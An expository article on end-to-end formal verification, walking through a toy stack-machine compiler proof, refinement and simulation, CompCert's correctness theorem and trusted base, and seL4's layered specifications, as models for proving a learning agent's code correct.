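# End-to-end verified software stacks as models for proving a learning agent's code correct

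## What a proof chain is, and what one for a learning agent would connect

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written requirement. The proofs are usually about source code, the text that programmers write. A compiler translates that text into machine instructions, which run on an operating system and a processor. An error in the compiler, operating system or processor can make a correct source program behave incorrectly. *Toward Verified Execution Environments* (Bevier, Hunt and Young, 1987) pointed to a "considerable assurance gap" between a specified system and its compiled code on real hardware. A proof chain is meant to close that gap with a series of machine-checked theorems. Each theorem links one description of the system to the next, more concrete one, and together they compose into a single theorem.

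Working proof chains exist for ordinary software. CompCert's connects C source to assembly, seL4's connects an abstract specification to a kernel binary, and CakeML's connects functions defined in logic to machine code and a processor. A learning agent, a program that chooses actions and changes its own behaviour based on data, would need a chain with some less familiar links.

Every chain starts from a specification, a formal statement of what a system may do. People or AI agents prove that the code meets it using a proof assistant, a program for writing definitions and proofs that a computer checks. The main ones are Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and Lean. A proof assistant is a large program and has bugs, but most of it only helps users find proofs. A small core, the proof checker, accepts or rejects every proof step, and only a bug there could let a false theorem through. The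 Computing Community Consortium (2018), a US computing-research body, likens these cores to checkers for a small set of axioms such as those of set theory. The proofs are long, and researchers measure the effort in person-years, where one person-year is one person's full-time work for a year.

### A compiler that fits on a page

McCarthy and Painter (1967), in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*, proved by hand the correctness of a compiler that translated sums of constants and variables into code for a machine with one accumulator and four instructions. Hutton and Bahr (2017), in *Compiling a 50-Year Journey*, credit them with the first paper on compiler verification, and Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, dates the first machine-checked compiler proof to 1972. Students now do a similar proof as an exercise. The version here follows Blazy (2023),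 in *Verified compilation*, with the instructions renamed.

An expression is a number n, a variable x, or a sum a + b. Numbers are the natural numbers, with no upper limit. A store s gives each variable its current number. Three equations fix what an expression means:

```
value(s, n)     = n
value(s, x)     = s(x)
value(s, a + b) = value(s, a) + value(s, b)
```

The target machine keeps a stack, a pile of numbers with access only at the top. Its instruction `push n` puts n on the pile, `load x` puts the value of x there, and `add` takes the top two numbers off and puts their sum back. (With fewer than two numbers on the stack, `add` does nothing.) Let `run(s, p, k)` be the stack that results when the machine executes the instruction list p in store s, starting from stack k. The compiler is three more equations, in which `++` joins lists:

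```
compile(n)     = [push n]
compile(x)     = [load x]
compile(a + b) = compile(a) ++ compile(b) ++ [add]
```

For 2 + 3 the compiler produces `[push 2, push 3, add]`. With the top of the stack written first, the machine goes from [] to [2], then to [3, 2], then to [5], and `value` also gives 5. That is a test of one expression. The correctness theorem covers every expression a and every store s:

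```
run(s, compile(a), []) = [value(s, a)]
```

The proof goes by induction on the structure of expressions: prove the claim for numbers and variables, then prove it for a + b on the assumption that it already holds for a and for b. A direct attempt gets stuck. When the machine reaches the code for b, the value of a is already lying on the stack, and the theorem only covers runs that begin with an empty one. The cure is to prove something stronger, for an arbitrary starting stack k, where `v :: k` means k with v on top:

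```
run(s, compile(a), k) = value(s, a) :: k
```

The induction also needs the lemma that running p ++ q gives the same stack as running p and then running q on the resulting stack. Each case is then short. For a number n, `push n` turns k into n :: k, and n is the value of the expression. A variable works the same way with `load x`. For a + b, the assumption about a shows that the code for a leaves value(s, a) :: k. The assumption about b, applied to that stack, shows that the code for b leaves value(s, b) :: value(s, a) :: k. The final `add` replaces the top two numbers with their sum, which is value(s, a + b) by definition. Setting k to the empty stack gives back the original theorem. The stronger statement was needed for situations like the run on 2 + 3, where the code for 3 started from the stack [2].

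### Joining it to a theorem about a program

Nothing so far bears on whether any particular source program is the right one. Suppose someone wants a program that doubles x, and writes x + x. The specification is that the result must be twice s(x), for every store s. A proof about the source takes one line, since value(s, x + x) = s(x) + s(x) = 2·s(x). The compiler theorem, applied to the same expression, gives run(s, compile(x + x), []) = [value(s, x + x)]. Work out what the compiler produces, substitute one equation into the other, and the result is

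```
run(s, [load x, load x, add], []) = [2·s(x)]
```

This is a claim about three machine instructions. It doesn't refer to the source language or the compiler, so a reader deciding whether to believe it can ignore the definitions of `value` and `compile`. The reader does have to accept the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a theorem to hold of the real machine (models, unverified tools, proof checker and hardware). Here the trusted base contains the requirement "twice s(x)", the definition of `run`, the proof checker, whatever loads the instructions into a physical device, and the device. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor*, Lööw, Kumar and colleagues (2019) make the same observation about chains with many layers, where only the proof checker and the top and bottom layers have to be trusted because proofs cover everything in between.

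A proof chain depends on unproved assumptions at both ends. At the top, a proof can't show that the specification is what the customer wanted. If the customer wanted x tripled, a proof checker will still accept a correct proof that the program doubles x. At the bottom, the correctness of any physical system rests on statistical assumptions about devices, as Moore (1988) points out in *A Mechanically Verified Language Implementation*.

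The doubling theorem is an instance of functional correctness, the property that code does everything its specification requires. This is stronger than never crashing, and stronger than a safety property, which guarantees only that something bad never happens. For example, "the program never returns an odd number" is a safety property of x + x, but a program that never returns anything also satisfies it. Compiler proofs have a similar gap. A verified compiler is usually defined as one that either reports an error or produces correct code. Leroy points out that a compiler that reports an error on every input therefore counts as verified, "although useless".

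### Refinement, and how people prove it

Real programs read input, write output and sometimes run forever, so comparing final values is not enough. A more general relation is refinement. A concrete system B refines an abstract system A when A allows every behaviour of B. A behaviour is what an outsider can observe of one run, which is its inputs and outputs and whether it stops. If Beh(X) is the set of behaviours of X, then B refines A when Beh(B) ⊆ Beh(A).

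The relation is inclusion rather than equality because abstract descriptions often leave choices open. In an example of Blazy's, two C functions each change a shared variable, and the sum f() + g() is 1 if f runs first and −1 if g does. C permits either order, and any compiler picks one, so the compiled program may have just one of the source's two behaviours. For compilers, refinement is called semantic preservation, which means that the compiled program behaves only as its source program allows. Leroy's definition adds the proviso that the source never performs an undefined operation, such as dividing by zero. Semantic preservation implies that if all behaviours of the source satisfy a specification, all behaviours of the compiled code do too, so one proof about the compiler covers every program and every specification of this form.

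People mostly prove a refinement by simulation, a method that matches the steps of one program with steps of another. They choose a relation between the two programs' states, show that it holds at the start, and show that each step on one side has matching steps on the other that restore it. For example, a slightly larger version of the toy compiler turns the assignment `x := x + 1` into `load x`, `push 1`, `add`, `store x`, so one source step matches four machine steps. The relation here is that the variables have the same values in both programs and the stack has nothing extra on it. It holds before and after the four steps but not in between, which the method allows.

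A simulation proof needs an extra condition if a source step may match no machine steps. Without one, the proof would accept a compiler that turns an endless loop into a program that stops at once, because every turn of the loop could match nothing. Blazy's remedy is to attach a natural number to each source state and require it to fall with every unmatched step. The number cannot fall forever, so if the source program never stops, the machine program must keep running too.

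Refinement means that every behaviour of the compiled code is one the source program allows. It is usually easier to prove the converse, that the machine can do what the source does, by following the source program and finding matching machine steps. This is enough if the machine is deterministic, because its only behaviour must then be the source's.

When a tool is too complicated to prove correct, translation validation leaves it unverified and checks each of its outputs. For a compiler, a separate program compares each source program with its compiled version and rejects any pair it cannot show to agree. Leroy notes that if this smaller checking program is proved correct, the compiler and checker together give guarantees as strong as those of a verified compiler.

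### Why links fail to join

If B refines A and C refines B, then C refines A, provided both proofs use the same definition of B. This follows because inclusion is transitive: Beh(C) ⊆ Beh(B) ⊆ Beh(A). People can therefore build long chains out of short proofs. Noce (2026) started from a textbook proof for a stack-machine compiler and wanted a lower-level target that accesses variables by memory address and keeps its stack in ordinary memory. He kept the old stack language as an intermediate stage and added further compilation steps beneath it so he could reuse the original proof.

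Real chains break when the proviso about B fails. Suppose the machine that runs `[load x, load x, add]` has 32-bit words, so sums wrap round at 2³², or 4,294,967,296. One team proves the compiler correct for a source language whose addition also wraps. Another team proves that x + x doubles x, using ordinary arithmetic. Both theorems are true, but when x is 3,000,000,000, the second gives 6,000,000,000 and the machine returns 1,705,032,704. The two teams have used the same plus sign for different operations, so there are two source languages, B and B′, and the second theorem implies nothing about the machine until someone proves a link between them.

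McCarthy and Painter dealt with this by assuming that the plus signs in their two languages stood for the same operation. Moore could not assume this because he was targeting an actual 32-bit processor design. In his assembly language, Piton, an addition of natural numbers has a precondition that the sum fits in the machine word, and his theorem covers only runs that violate no precondition. The mismatch remains, so anyone who builds on the theorem has to prove that their own sums stay in range.

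Such mismatches also occur outside arithmetic. *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System* (Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues, 2021) attributes bugs at the interfaces between layers to developers working from subtly different assumptions, and recommends proving both neighbouring layers against one formal model of the interface. Lööw and colleagues found a mismatch when they joined the CakeML compiler's proof to that of a processor. The compiler's top-level theorem assumed, among many other things, that certain pointers were aligned in memory, and this part of the assumption was inconsistent. A theorem of the form "if P then Q" is trivially true when P can never hold, so the proof checker had rightly accepted it. The fault, which was easy to fix, surfaced only when somebody tried to prove the assumption for a particular machine. Lööw and colleagues also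 remark that the place in a stack of verified processors that nobody has yet connected to anything "remains a 'might' rather than a demonstrated 'can'". The same seems true of separately verified parts in general.

Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI), in Austin, Texas, made the first attempt at a whole chain in the late 1980s. Bevier, Hunt, Moore and Young's *Special Issue on System Verification* (1989) presented a gate-level design for a processor, the FM8502, along with an assembler, linker and loader for Piton, a compiler for a small language related to Pascal, and a simple operating-system kernel. The group proved all four with one tool, Nqthm, and designed each layer to support the one above because, as Moore put it, "one must be able to stack verified components". The FM8502's design was incompatible with commercial fabrication tools and could not be manufactured, so Hunt and Bishop Brock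 designed and verified a successor, the FM9001, and Moore moved the assembler and its proof to it. Matt Wilding then wrote and verified a program that plays Nim. The chip, the Piton compiler and the game all worked the first time, without conventional testing beforehand. But the chain was narrow. Lööw and colleagues quote Moore's description of its source languages as "too simple to be of practical use", without input or output, and add that the verified compilers could not themselves run on the stack.

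### The parts of a learning agent

One example of a learning agent is a cart that carries parts across a factory floor, steers by camera and improves with practice. A proof chain for it would have to cover several pieces of code, everything beneath them, and a statement at the top.

The inference code evaluates a trained model, such as a neural network, on an input. It takes the model's parameters, which may be billions of numbers, and an input such as a camera image, and outputs more numbers, perhaps an estimated position for each obstacle. Functional correctness here would mean that the code computes the mathematical function the parameters define. Because the code treats the parameters as data, the same theorem would cover both a well-trained network and a badly trained one.

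The learning update takes the current parameters and a batch of experience (what the cart saw, what it did and how well that went) and produces new parameters. A common form is gradient descent, θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L measures the error on the batch, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Some developers train a model once in a data centre, then load the final parameters onto the cart as a fixed file. If the cart keeps learning while it works, the update runs between actions, and any theorem about the cart has to hold for whichever parameters the update has produced so far.

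The planning code computes actions from the current state, a goal, and a model of the environment, which describes where each move can lead, with what probability and what penalty. It outputs a next move, a sequence of moves, or a policy, which is a rule that assigns a move to every state. The inference code supplies the current state, and the agent may have learned the model of the environment. In an agent that consists of a language model and some tools, however, the inference code produces text, a surrounding program turns the text into actions, and much of the planning happens inside the network, where there is no separate planning code.

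All of these parts depend on the layers that any program needs. The compiler translates the other parts' source code into machine instructions. The operating system takes requests from programs and signals from devices, and gives each program its memory, its share of processor time and its messages. The processor takes instructions and the contents of memory, and produces the next state of the registers and memory. An instruction-set model, which formally describes what each machine instruction does, connects the compiler to the processor. It is the B of the composition rule, because the compiler's proof uses it as the target and the processor's proof uses it as the specification.

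The top-level statement, A, is a specification rather than code. Given assumptions about the surroundings, it classifies each possible history of the agent's observations and actions as allowed or forbidden. For the cart, it might be a safety property, such as never entering an occupied zone, or it might require more, such as every part arriving within ten minutes if the route is clear. Each layer below would have to connect to the terms of that statement. A rule about occupied zones, for example, needs a definition somewhere in the chain that relates a person on the floor to the pixels that the inference code receives.

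## CompCert: from C source to assembly

CompCert is an optimising C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Xavier Leroy started the project in the mid-2000s at Inria, the French computer-science institute, and released the first public version in 2008. He and his colleagues wrote most of the compiler in the Rocq proof assistant's own programming language and proved it correct in Rocq. Leroy wanted a compiler that developers of critical embedded software could use, so it had to accept C and produce reasonably fast, compact code. In 2009 it generated assembly only for PowerPC processors, which were popular in avionics. It now also supports ARM, x86 and RISC-V, and accepts almost all of C.

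### The theorem and its condition

Write S ⇓ B when a program S can run with behaviour B. Besides stopping or running forever, a run in CompCert can "go wrong" by performing an undefined operation. S is safe if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. Suppose the compiler turns a source program S into assembly code C without reporting an error. Semantic preservation is then

```
if S is safe, then for every behaviour B:   C ⇓ B  implies  S ⇓ B
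```

*The structure of CompCert*, from AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, gives an example of what can happen to an unsafe program. The program declares an array `t` with two elements, `t[0]` and `t[1]`, and then writes 1 to `t[2]`. The compiled code does not check array bounds, so it writes the 1 somewhere on the stack. If that location is unused padding, the program ends normally. If it holds the function's return address, the processor jumps to address 1, with unpredictable effects. CompCert may also delete the write because nothing reads `t`. The theorem permits all three outcomes.

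In the current Rocq source, CompCert's *Module Complements* contains a version of the theorem without the condition "if S is safe". In this version, each behaviour of the assembly code either equals a behaviour of the C program or "improves upon" one that goes wrong, by replacing it with a more defined behaviour. This gives little assurance about an unsafe program, since the compiler determines the replacement.

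Somebody therefore has to prove safety separately. For the factory cart's inference code, that would include showing that every array index computed from an image or a parameter file stays within its array, whatever parameters the learning update has produced. AbsInt also sells Astrée, an analyser that can automatically prove some programs free of such errors. It never misses an error of the kinds it covers, but it can raise false alarms.

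### Why the proofs run in the other direction

The theorem starts from what the machine does and concludes that the C program allows it. Most of the proofs inside CompCert establish the converse:

```
for every B that does not go wrong:   S ⇓ B  implies  C ⇓ B
```

Leroy found this direction much easier to prove. A proof in the other direction would have to account for machine states partway through a source step, which don't correspond to any state of the source program.

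The converse is enough if S is safe and the assembly code is deterministic. S then has some behaviour B that doesn't go wrong, and the assembly code can also run with behaviour B. Because the assembly code is deterministic, B is its only behaviour, so S allows everything that the assembly code does.

For a program to have "only one behaviour", its surroundings must be deterministic too, so that its past outputs determine its next input. Leroy states this assumption explicitly. The input from a cart's camera isn't determined this way, but one can still apply the theorem separately to each way the surroundings might respond, and so cover all of them.

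C leaves some choices to the compiler, such as whether f or g runs first in f() + g(). In 2009 Leroy avoided this by starting the theorem from Clight, a simplified C with a fixed order of evaluation. Today's theorem starts from CompCert C, a fuller language, and the first verified pass picks one of the permitted orders.

### The passes

The compiler of 2009 had 14 passes and eight intermediate languages. CompCert (2025), the commented source of version 3.16, lists 20 verified passes and ten languages, counting C and assembly:

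| Language | What a program looks like at this stage |
|---|---|
| CompCert C | C after parsing and type-checking |
| Clight | Expressions have no side effects and a fixed order of evaluation |
| C#minor | Each `+` is specifically an integer, pointer or floating-point addition; loops have a simpler form |
| Cminor | Variables whose address the program uses have places in a block of stack memory |
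| CminorSel | Operators correspond to instructions of the target processor |
| RTL | Each function is a graph of simple instructions over an unlimited supply of temporary variables |
| LTL | Processor registers and stack slots replace the temporaries |
| Linear | The graph has become a list with labels and jumps |
| Mach | Every stack slot has a definite position in memory |
| Asm | Instructions are those of the target processor, plus some pseudo-instructions |

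Most of the optimisations rewrite RTL into better RTL. They replace calls to small functions with the functions' bodies, compute constants in advance, reuse results and delete useless instructions. Leroy called the compiler itself "unremarkable", with textbook techniques from the early 1990s. He used unusually many languages, some only slightly different from each other, because separate languages made the proofs more convenient. Each language has a formal definition, and each pass has a simulation proof. In 2009 a pass took between 1,500 and 3,000 lines of Rocq to specify and prove. The passes compose by the rule for refinements because neighbouring passes use the same definition of the language between them.

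### Register allocation and its checker

The pass from RTL to LTL decides where each temporary will live. Registers are fast but few, and the rest of the temporaries have to go on the stack. The left column below is a small RTL program that computes x² + x. The right column is the same program after the compiler has put x and b in register r1 and a in register r2:

```
1:  a = x * x          r2 = r1 * r1
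2:  b = a + x          r1 = r2 + r1
3:  return b           return r1
```

The compiler first works backwards through the code to find which temporaries are live at each point, meaning that the program may still use their current values. Line 3 uses b. Line 2 computes b from a and x, so both are live between lines 1 and 2. Before line 1, only x is live. Leroy proved that the computed sets contain every live temporary, but did not prove that they contain nothing else, since extra entries only waste registers.

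Two temporaries that are live at the same time interfere. The compiler builds a graph with an edge between each interfering pair, here just a and x, and must give every temporary a "colour" (a register or stack slot) that differs from its neighbours'. Finding a good colouring of a large graph is hard, and the algorithm that CompCert used, by George and Appel, is difficult to prove correct. Leroy therefore wrote it in ordinary OCaml, without a proof, and wrote a small checker in Rocq that he did prove correct. Compilation stops unless the checker confirms that interfering temporaries have different locations, that no temporary is in a register it conflicts with (such as one that a function call overwrites), and that integers and floating-point numbers are in the right kinds of register.

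With a valid colouring, the simulation proof still needs the right relation between the two programs. Leroy's relation requires a temporary to have the same value as its assigned location only if the temporary is live at the current point. Requiring this of every temporary would be too strong. If x is 3, then after line 2 the RTL program still has x = 3, while r1 contains 12. Only b is live at that point, and b and r1 are both 12, so the relation holds. Checking that each instruction preserves it is then routine.

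*Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) extends the idea from colouring to the whole allocator, including moves to and from the stack. Its validator compares the programs before and after allocation by working backwards through a set of required equations. In the example, the return requires b = r1. Line 2 satisfies this and adds two requirements, a = r2 and x = r1. Line 1 satisfies a = r2 and leaves x = r1, which holds at the start if the caller puts the argument in r1. If a faulty allocator also put a in r1, line 2 would require both a = r1 and x = r1. Line 1 overwrites r1 without changing x, so the validator would reject the program. Without the check, the compiled code would return 18 instead of 12 for x = 3.

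The Rocq proof for this validator took 900 lines. The proof for the original allocation and spilling passes had taken 4,300, even though the colouring step was unverified. A later proof of the colouring algorithm brought the total for a fully verified version above 10,000. In tests, the validator raised no false alarms and caught several mistakes in Rideau and Leroy's own allocator. CompCert adopted an allocator of this kind in version 2.0 (June 2013).

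A validator also lets people change the untrusted part freely. In Gallium's *register allocation*, an intern in Leroy's research group describes replacing the allocator with one that used an integer-programming solver. He had to update the validator for changes elsewhere in the compiler, but he did not have to prove anything about the solver. This could also work for an agent that proposes plans by an opaque method, if a small program can check the plans.

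CompCert's correctness theorem allows compilation to fail on a correct program, and this does happen. AbsInt's *CompCert Release 25.04* (2025) mentions a fix for an internal failure on ARM functions with many floating-point arguments. Such a failure is an annoyance during development, but a cart that plans as it moves would have no plan if its checker rejected every one, so such an agent also needs a safe default action.

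### What the theorem assumes, and the bugs found there

In *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) reviewed CompCert's trusted base and the bugs people had found in it.

The formal definition of C, at the top of the stack, may differ from the C standard or from what programmers expect. For example, CompCert's definition gives programs unlimited memory, so a request for more memory always succeeds. In principle, a verified optimisation could delete a program's check for a failed request, because the check never matters under this definition. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimisation that does this.

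The theorem starts from a syntax tree, which the compiler must first build from text. CompCert has had a verified parser since 2014, but an unverified step called elaboration then simplifies the tree and works out the types. In one bug, a program had a three-byte global array `t`, then declared a four-byte local `t` and, on the same line, another array of size `sizeof(t)`. CompCert made the new array three bytes long instead of the four required by the C standard. The release notes for version 3.17 (February 2026), reproduced in NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*, list further fixes to elaboration. A user can remove elaboration from the trusted base by printing the elaborated program as C and verifying that version.

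CompCert's proof also assumes that Rocq, the proof checker, is correct. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Rocq, but think it very unlikely that someone would exploit one by accident and not notice. To get a compiler that runs, Leroy's group uses Rocq's extraction tool, which removes the proofs and translates the remaining functions into OCaml. The extraction tool and the OCaml compiler are unverified. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no extraction bug that had made CompCert produce wrong code.

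The external OCaml procedures, such as the register allocator, carry a subtler risk. A Rocq function always returns the same result for the same argument, but an OCaml function can keep a counter and return 1, then 2, then 3. If Rocq code calls such a function twice with the same argument, one can prove that the results are equal even though they differ when the program runs. CompCert would be vulnerable only if it called a procedure twice on the same input and relied on getting the same answer. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this unlikely but not obviously impossible.

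Most of the bugs turned up between the abstract assembly code in the theorem and the text that the compiler prints. Some abstract instructions are pseudo-instructions, such as "copy this block of memory", which unverified OCaml code expands into real ones. An error in expanding memory copies silently produced wrong code on four processor families. Because of another bug, the compiler printed some fused multiply-add instructions (which compute a × b + c in one step) with their arguments in the wrong order.

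The assembly model also contained errors. On several processors, it omitted registers that a pseudo-instruction overwrites. This seems to have done no harm, because CompCert happened to keep nothing important in them. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did use them, written a correctness proof that the proof checker accepted, and released a compiler that generates wrong code.

The system's assembler and linker must also be trusted. AbsInt's tool Valex compares the finished executable with CompCert's abstract assembly code, though AbsInt says it can check only PowerPC executables. Linking with code from other compilers requires the further assumption that they follow the same conventions as CompCert. Two compilers may disagree, for instance, about what fills the upper half of a 64-bit register that holds a 32-bit number. CompCert has no formal statement of these conventions,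 so its compliance with them can't be proved.

All the problems that Monniaux and Boulmé report were in unverified parts. They argue that researchers spend too much effort on removing extraction and axioms from the trusted base, though neither had caused such bugs, and too little on testing the assembly model and the printer. For a new chain, this suggests writing systematic tests for each unverified part as early as possible.

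### Random testing

The best-known evidence for CompCert comes from attempts to find bugs in it. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to generate random C programs. Each program has only one correct result, so if it gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

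CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC miscompiled the comparison `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the result should always be 1, but the compiled code returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, and Leroy responded by moving C's integer conversions into the verified part. Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of PowerPC, which placed no limit on a number that has to fit in 16 bits. As a result, CompCert tried to reserve 44,432 bytes of stack in a single instruction, and the assembler rejected the code.

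After those fixes, Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing the CompCert version under development in early 2011 and found no wrong-code errors. They found such errors in every other compiler they tested. They aimed Csmith mainly at optimisations, where CompCert's proofs apply and where they had found many bugs in other compilers, so this result is good evidence that the proofs work. However, it covers only part of C, because Csmith produced no floating-point arithmetic, dynamic memory allocation, recursion or function pointers.

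Regehr, one of Csmith's authors, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through 2.1, and again found no miscompilation. With their optimisers switched off, GCC made one mistake in the two million tests and Clang (LLVM's C compiler) made none. Regehr argued for CompCert on the grounds that it generates better code than GCC and Clang do without optimisation, and that with optimisation on, they would miscompile a few programs in a million. Leroy replied that Csmith was still useful to him because it found cases in which CompCert stopped with an internal error.

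### Floating-point arithmetic

Neural networks compute mostly with floating-point numbers, which Csmith left untested. CompCert 1.11, released in July 2012, added a full formalisation of floating-point arithmetic based on the Rocq library Flocq. Basic operations follow the IEEE 754 standard and round to the nearest representable number. The sum of two numbers is therefore a specific pattern of bits, which the compiled program must reproduce.

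Because of rounding, the compiler can't rearrange sums as it could with real numbers. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 is 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) is 0, because −10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to −10¹⁶. The C standard lets compilers replace a separate multiplication and addition with a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice, so the results can differ slightly. According to Monniaux and Boulmé, CompCert uses the fused instruction only where the source program explicitly asks for it. GCC's `-ffast-math` option gives up standard behaviour for speed.

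CompCert's treatment of floating-point arithmetic assumes that nothing changes the processor's rounding mode while the program runs. On processors without floating-point hardware, it also assumes that the library routines replacing the missing instructions are correct.

CompCert's theorem guarantees that the assembly code makes the same rounding errors as the C program, but it doesn't bound their size. A bound on how far a network's output can be from the real-number formula has to be proved for the C code, and the theorem then implies that the same bound holds for the assembly.

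Speed is a bigger obstacle for inference code. CompCert's developers report that, on their benchmarks, code compiled with CompCert runs about 10% slower than code compiled with GCC 4 at optimisation level 1, and 20% slower than at level 3. They add that CompCert does worse on programs with many matrix computations because it lacks aggressive loop optimisations. Neural network inference consists largely of such computations. CompCert also has no model of concurrency, so its theorem does not cover multithreaded programs.

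### What it cost

In 2009 Leroy reported that CompCert comprised 42,000 lines of Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of the lines, the language definitions 10% and the proofs 76%, so there were more than five lines of proof for every line of compiler. AbsInt reports 100,000 lines and six person-years in an overview based on a 2018 paper. Between the two reports, the project added processors, 64-bit integers, the floating-point formalisation, the parser proof and more optimisations. The number of lines per person-year rose only slightly, from about 14,000 to 17,000.

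These figures leave out the work of getting a regulator to accept the compiler. In March 2026 CompCert's developers announced its qualification for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. They called this "a huge effort" by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus. It was the first time anyone could claim certification credit for critical avionics software from using a compiler.

### Proofs above the compiler

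To get a theorem about assembly code, a user needs a theorem about the C program that uses CompCert's definition of C. The Verified Software Toolchain (VST) is a logic for proving such theorems in Rocq. It is a separation logic, which describes memory as pieces that do not overlap, so that a proof about code that changes one piece can ignore the others. Its statements have the form {P} M {Q}: if M starts in a state that satisfies P, it never goes wrong, and if it finishes, the final state satisfies Q. For the doubling program with unsigned 32-bit numbers, one could prove

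```
{x < 2³¹}   y = x + x;   {y = 2x}
```

The precondition P keeps the sum in range. In the earlier example, the two teams' proofs lacked this guarantee, which was needed to connect them. A program that loops forever satisfies any such statement, so the statement is weaker than full functional correctness.

VST and CompCert share a definition of C, so their proofs can be combined into one that holds for the assembly code of a complete program. Proofs made with other tools are harder to combine with CompCert's. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser, who led the design of seL4, as saying that his team did not use CompCert because it is in a different logic from their Isabelle proofs and they could not be certain that the two made the same assumptions about C. His team instead checks the binary that GCC produces.

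Other projects generate the C code. Vélus compiles part of Lustre, a language for control software, directly to Clight, so it bypasses CompCert's parser and elaboration. CertiCoq translates functions written in Rocq into Clight, and Œuf translates them into Cminor. Someone could write a planner as a mathematical function in Rocq, prove theorems about it there, and compile it with CertiCoq or Œuf and then CompCert. The planner would bypass the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler, but both would stay in the trusted base because Leroy's group uses them to build CompCert. CertiCoq has to remove the proofs, represent functions as data, and arrange trees and lists in memory, with a garbage collector to reclaim memory the program no longer needs. In 2026 an AI agent wrote a proof for CertiCoq, which is covered with other AI-written proofs in "Whole systems proved at the binary level with AI agents".

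This approach suits algorithms better than whole agents. Rocq functions must terminate, and they can't read a camera or send a command to a motor. An agent's endless control loop would have to be in the surrounding C code, and the proof would have to cover calls between that code and the Rocq functions.

Calls between modules are a weak point. CompCert's original theorem covers only complete programs. Later extensions cover modules translated by different compilers, but they do not preserve VST's guarantees. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation*, trace the problem to differing assumptions about other modules. A statement {P} M {Q} covers every state that M can reach, including states after it has called another module. The compiler's theorem about M alone assumes nothing about what that other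 module does, so it can't establish the statement for states after the call.

Wu and colleagues' solution is a property they call open safety. It attaches conditions to each call and return at a module's boundary, and requires only that the module not go wrong as long as the other modules meet theirs. They proved that CompCertO, a variant of CompCert for separately compiled modules, preserves open safety from C to assembly. They also built a verified compiler for Owlang, a small language with part of Rust's system for tracking which code owns each piece of memory. The ownership check rules out using memory after the program has released it, but not division by zero or an index out of range, so those need separate proofs.

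The test case is a hash map, a table for looking up values by key. Its linked lists are written in Owlang and its array in C, and code in each language calls code in the other. The modules were verified separately and compiled with different compilers, and a proof shows that the linked assembly code is safe. An agent that combines one team's inference library with another team's planner would need the same kind of theorem at a much larger scale.

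## seL4: from an abstract specification to a kernel binary

If a planner and an inference library run as separate programs, the operating system can stop a fault in one from corrupting the other's memory. That protection depends on the operating system being correct. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that link an abstract specification to the kernel's binary code. Other proofs show that the specification isolates programs from one another. Gerwin Klein, June Andronick, Gernot Heiser and their colleagues at NICTA, an Australian research institute, and at UNSW Sydney finished the proof for the C code in July 2009. They added the proofs about security and the binary over the next four years.

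### What a microkernel does

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs in the processor's privileged mode, with access to all of the hardware, so nothing protects the rest of the system from a kernel bug. A microkernel reduces this risk by leaving device drivers, file systems and networking to ordinary programs. seL4 provides little more than threads, a separate address space for each program's memory, and messages between programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

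A program can make six kinds of request to the seL4 kernel, called system calls, and five of them require a capability. A capability is a token in the kernel's memory that refers to one object and lists what its holder may do with it. On the factory cart, the planner could have a capability to send messages to the motor controller but none for the controller's memory. The sixth system call, yield, hands the processor back to the scheduler.

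*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains how seL4 was designed to make proofs easier. The verified version uses one processor core and keeps interrupts mostly switched off, so the proofs rarely have to account for other code running partway through an operation. During long operations, such as deleting an object, the kernel checks for waiting interrupts at a few chosen points. For most calls, it checks all the arguments before changing anything, and the work that follows can't fail, so it doesn't have to undo half-finished operations. seL4 also lets programs decide how to allocate memory. A program with a capability for a free block asks the kernel to turn it into, say, a thread, and the proofs only have to cover that mechanism.

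### Four descriptions of one kernel

The main proof connects four descriptions of seL4. Suppose that threads A and B have priority 5, thread C has priority 3, all three are ready to run, and A calls yield. The descriptions determine the next thread as follows:

| Description | What runs next |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Any thread that is ready, or the idle thread, which does nothing. A, B, C and idle are all allowed |
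| Executable specification | The first ready thread in the highest-priority queue that has one. This is B, because threads of equal priority take turns |
| C code | The same thread, found through an array of linked lists with one list per priority |
| Binary | The same thread, found by Arm instructions that load and compare memory addresses |

The abstract specification covers everything a program can observe, down to the binary format of each call's arguments. It mostly uses 32-bit words instead of unlimited numbers, which avoids the kind of mismatch in the doubling example, where the two teams' plus signs meant different things. But it leaves many choices open, including the whole scheduling policy. A scheduler that always picked the idle thread would satisfy the rule in the first row, even though no program would ever run. The executable specification rules out such a scheduler, so any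 guarantee that the cart's planner gets processor time has to start from that specification.

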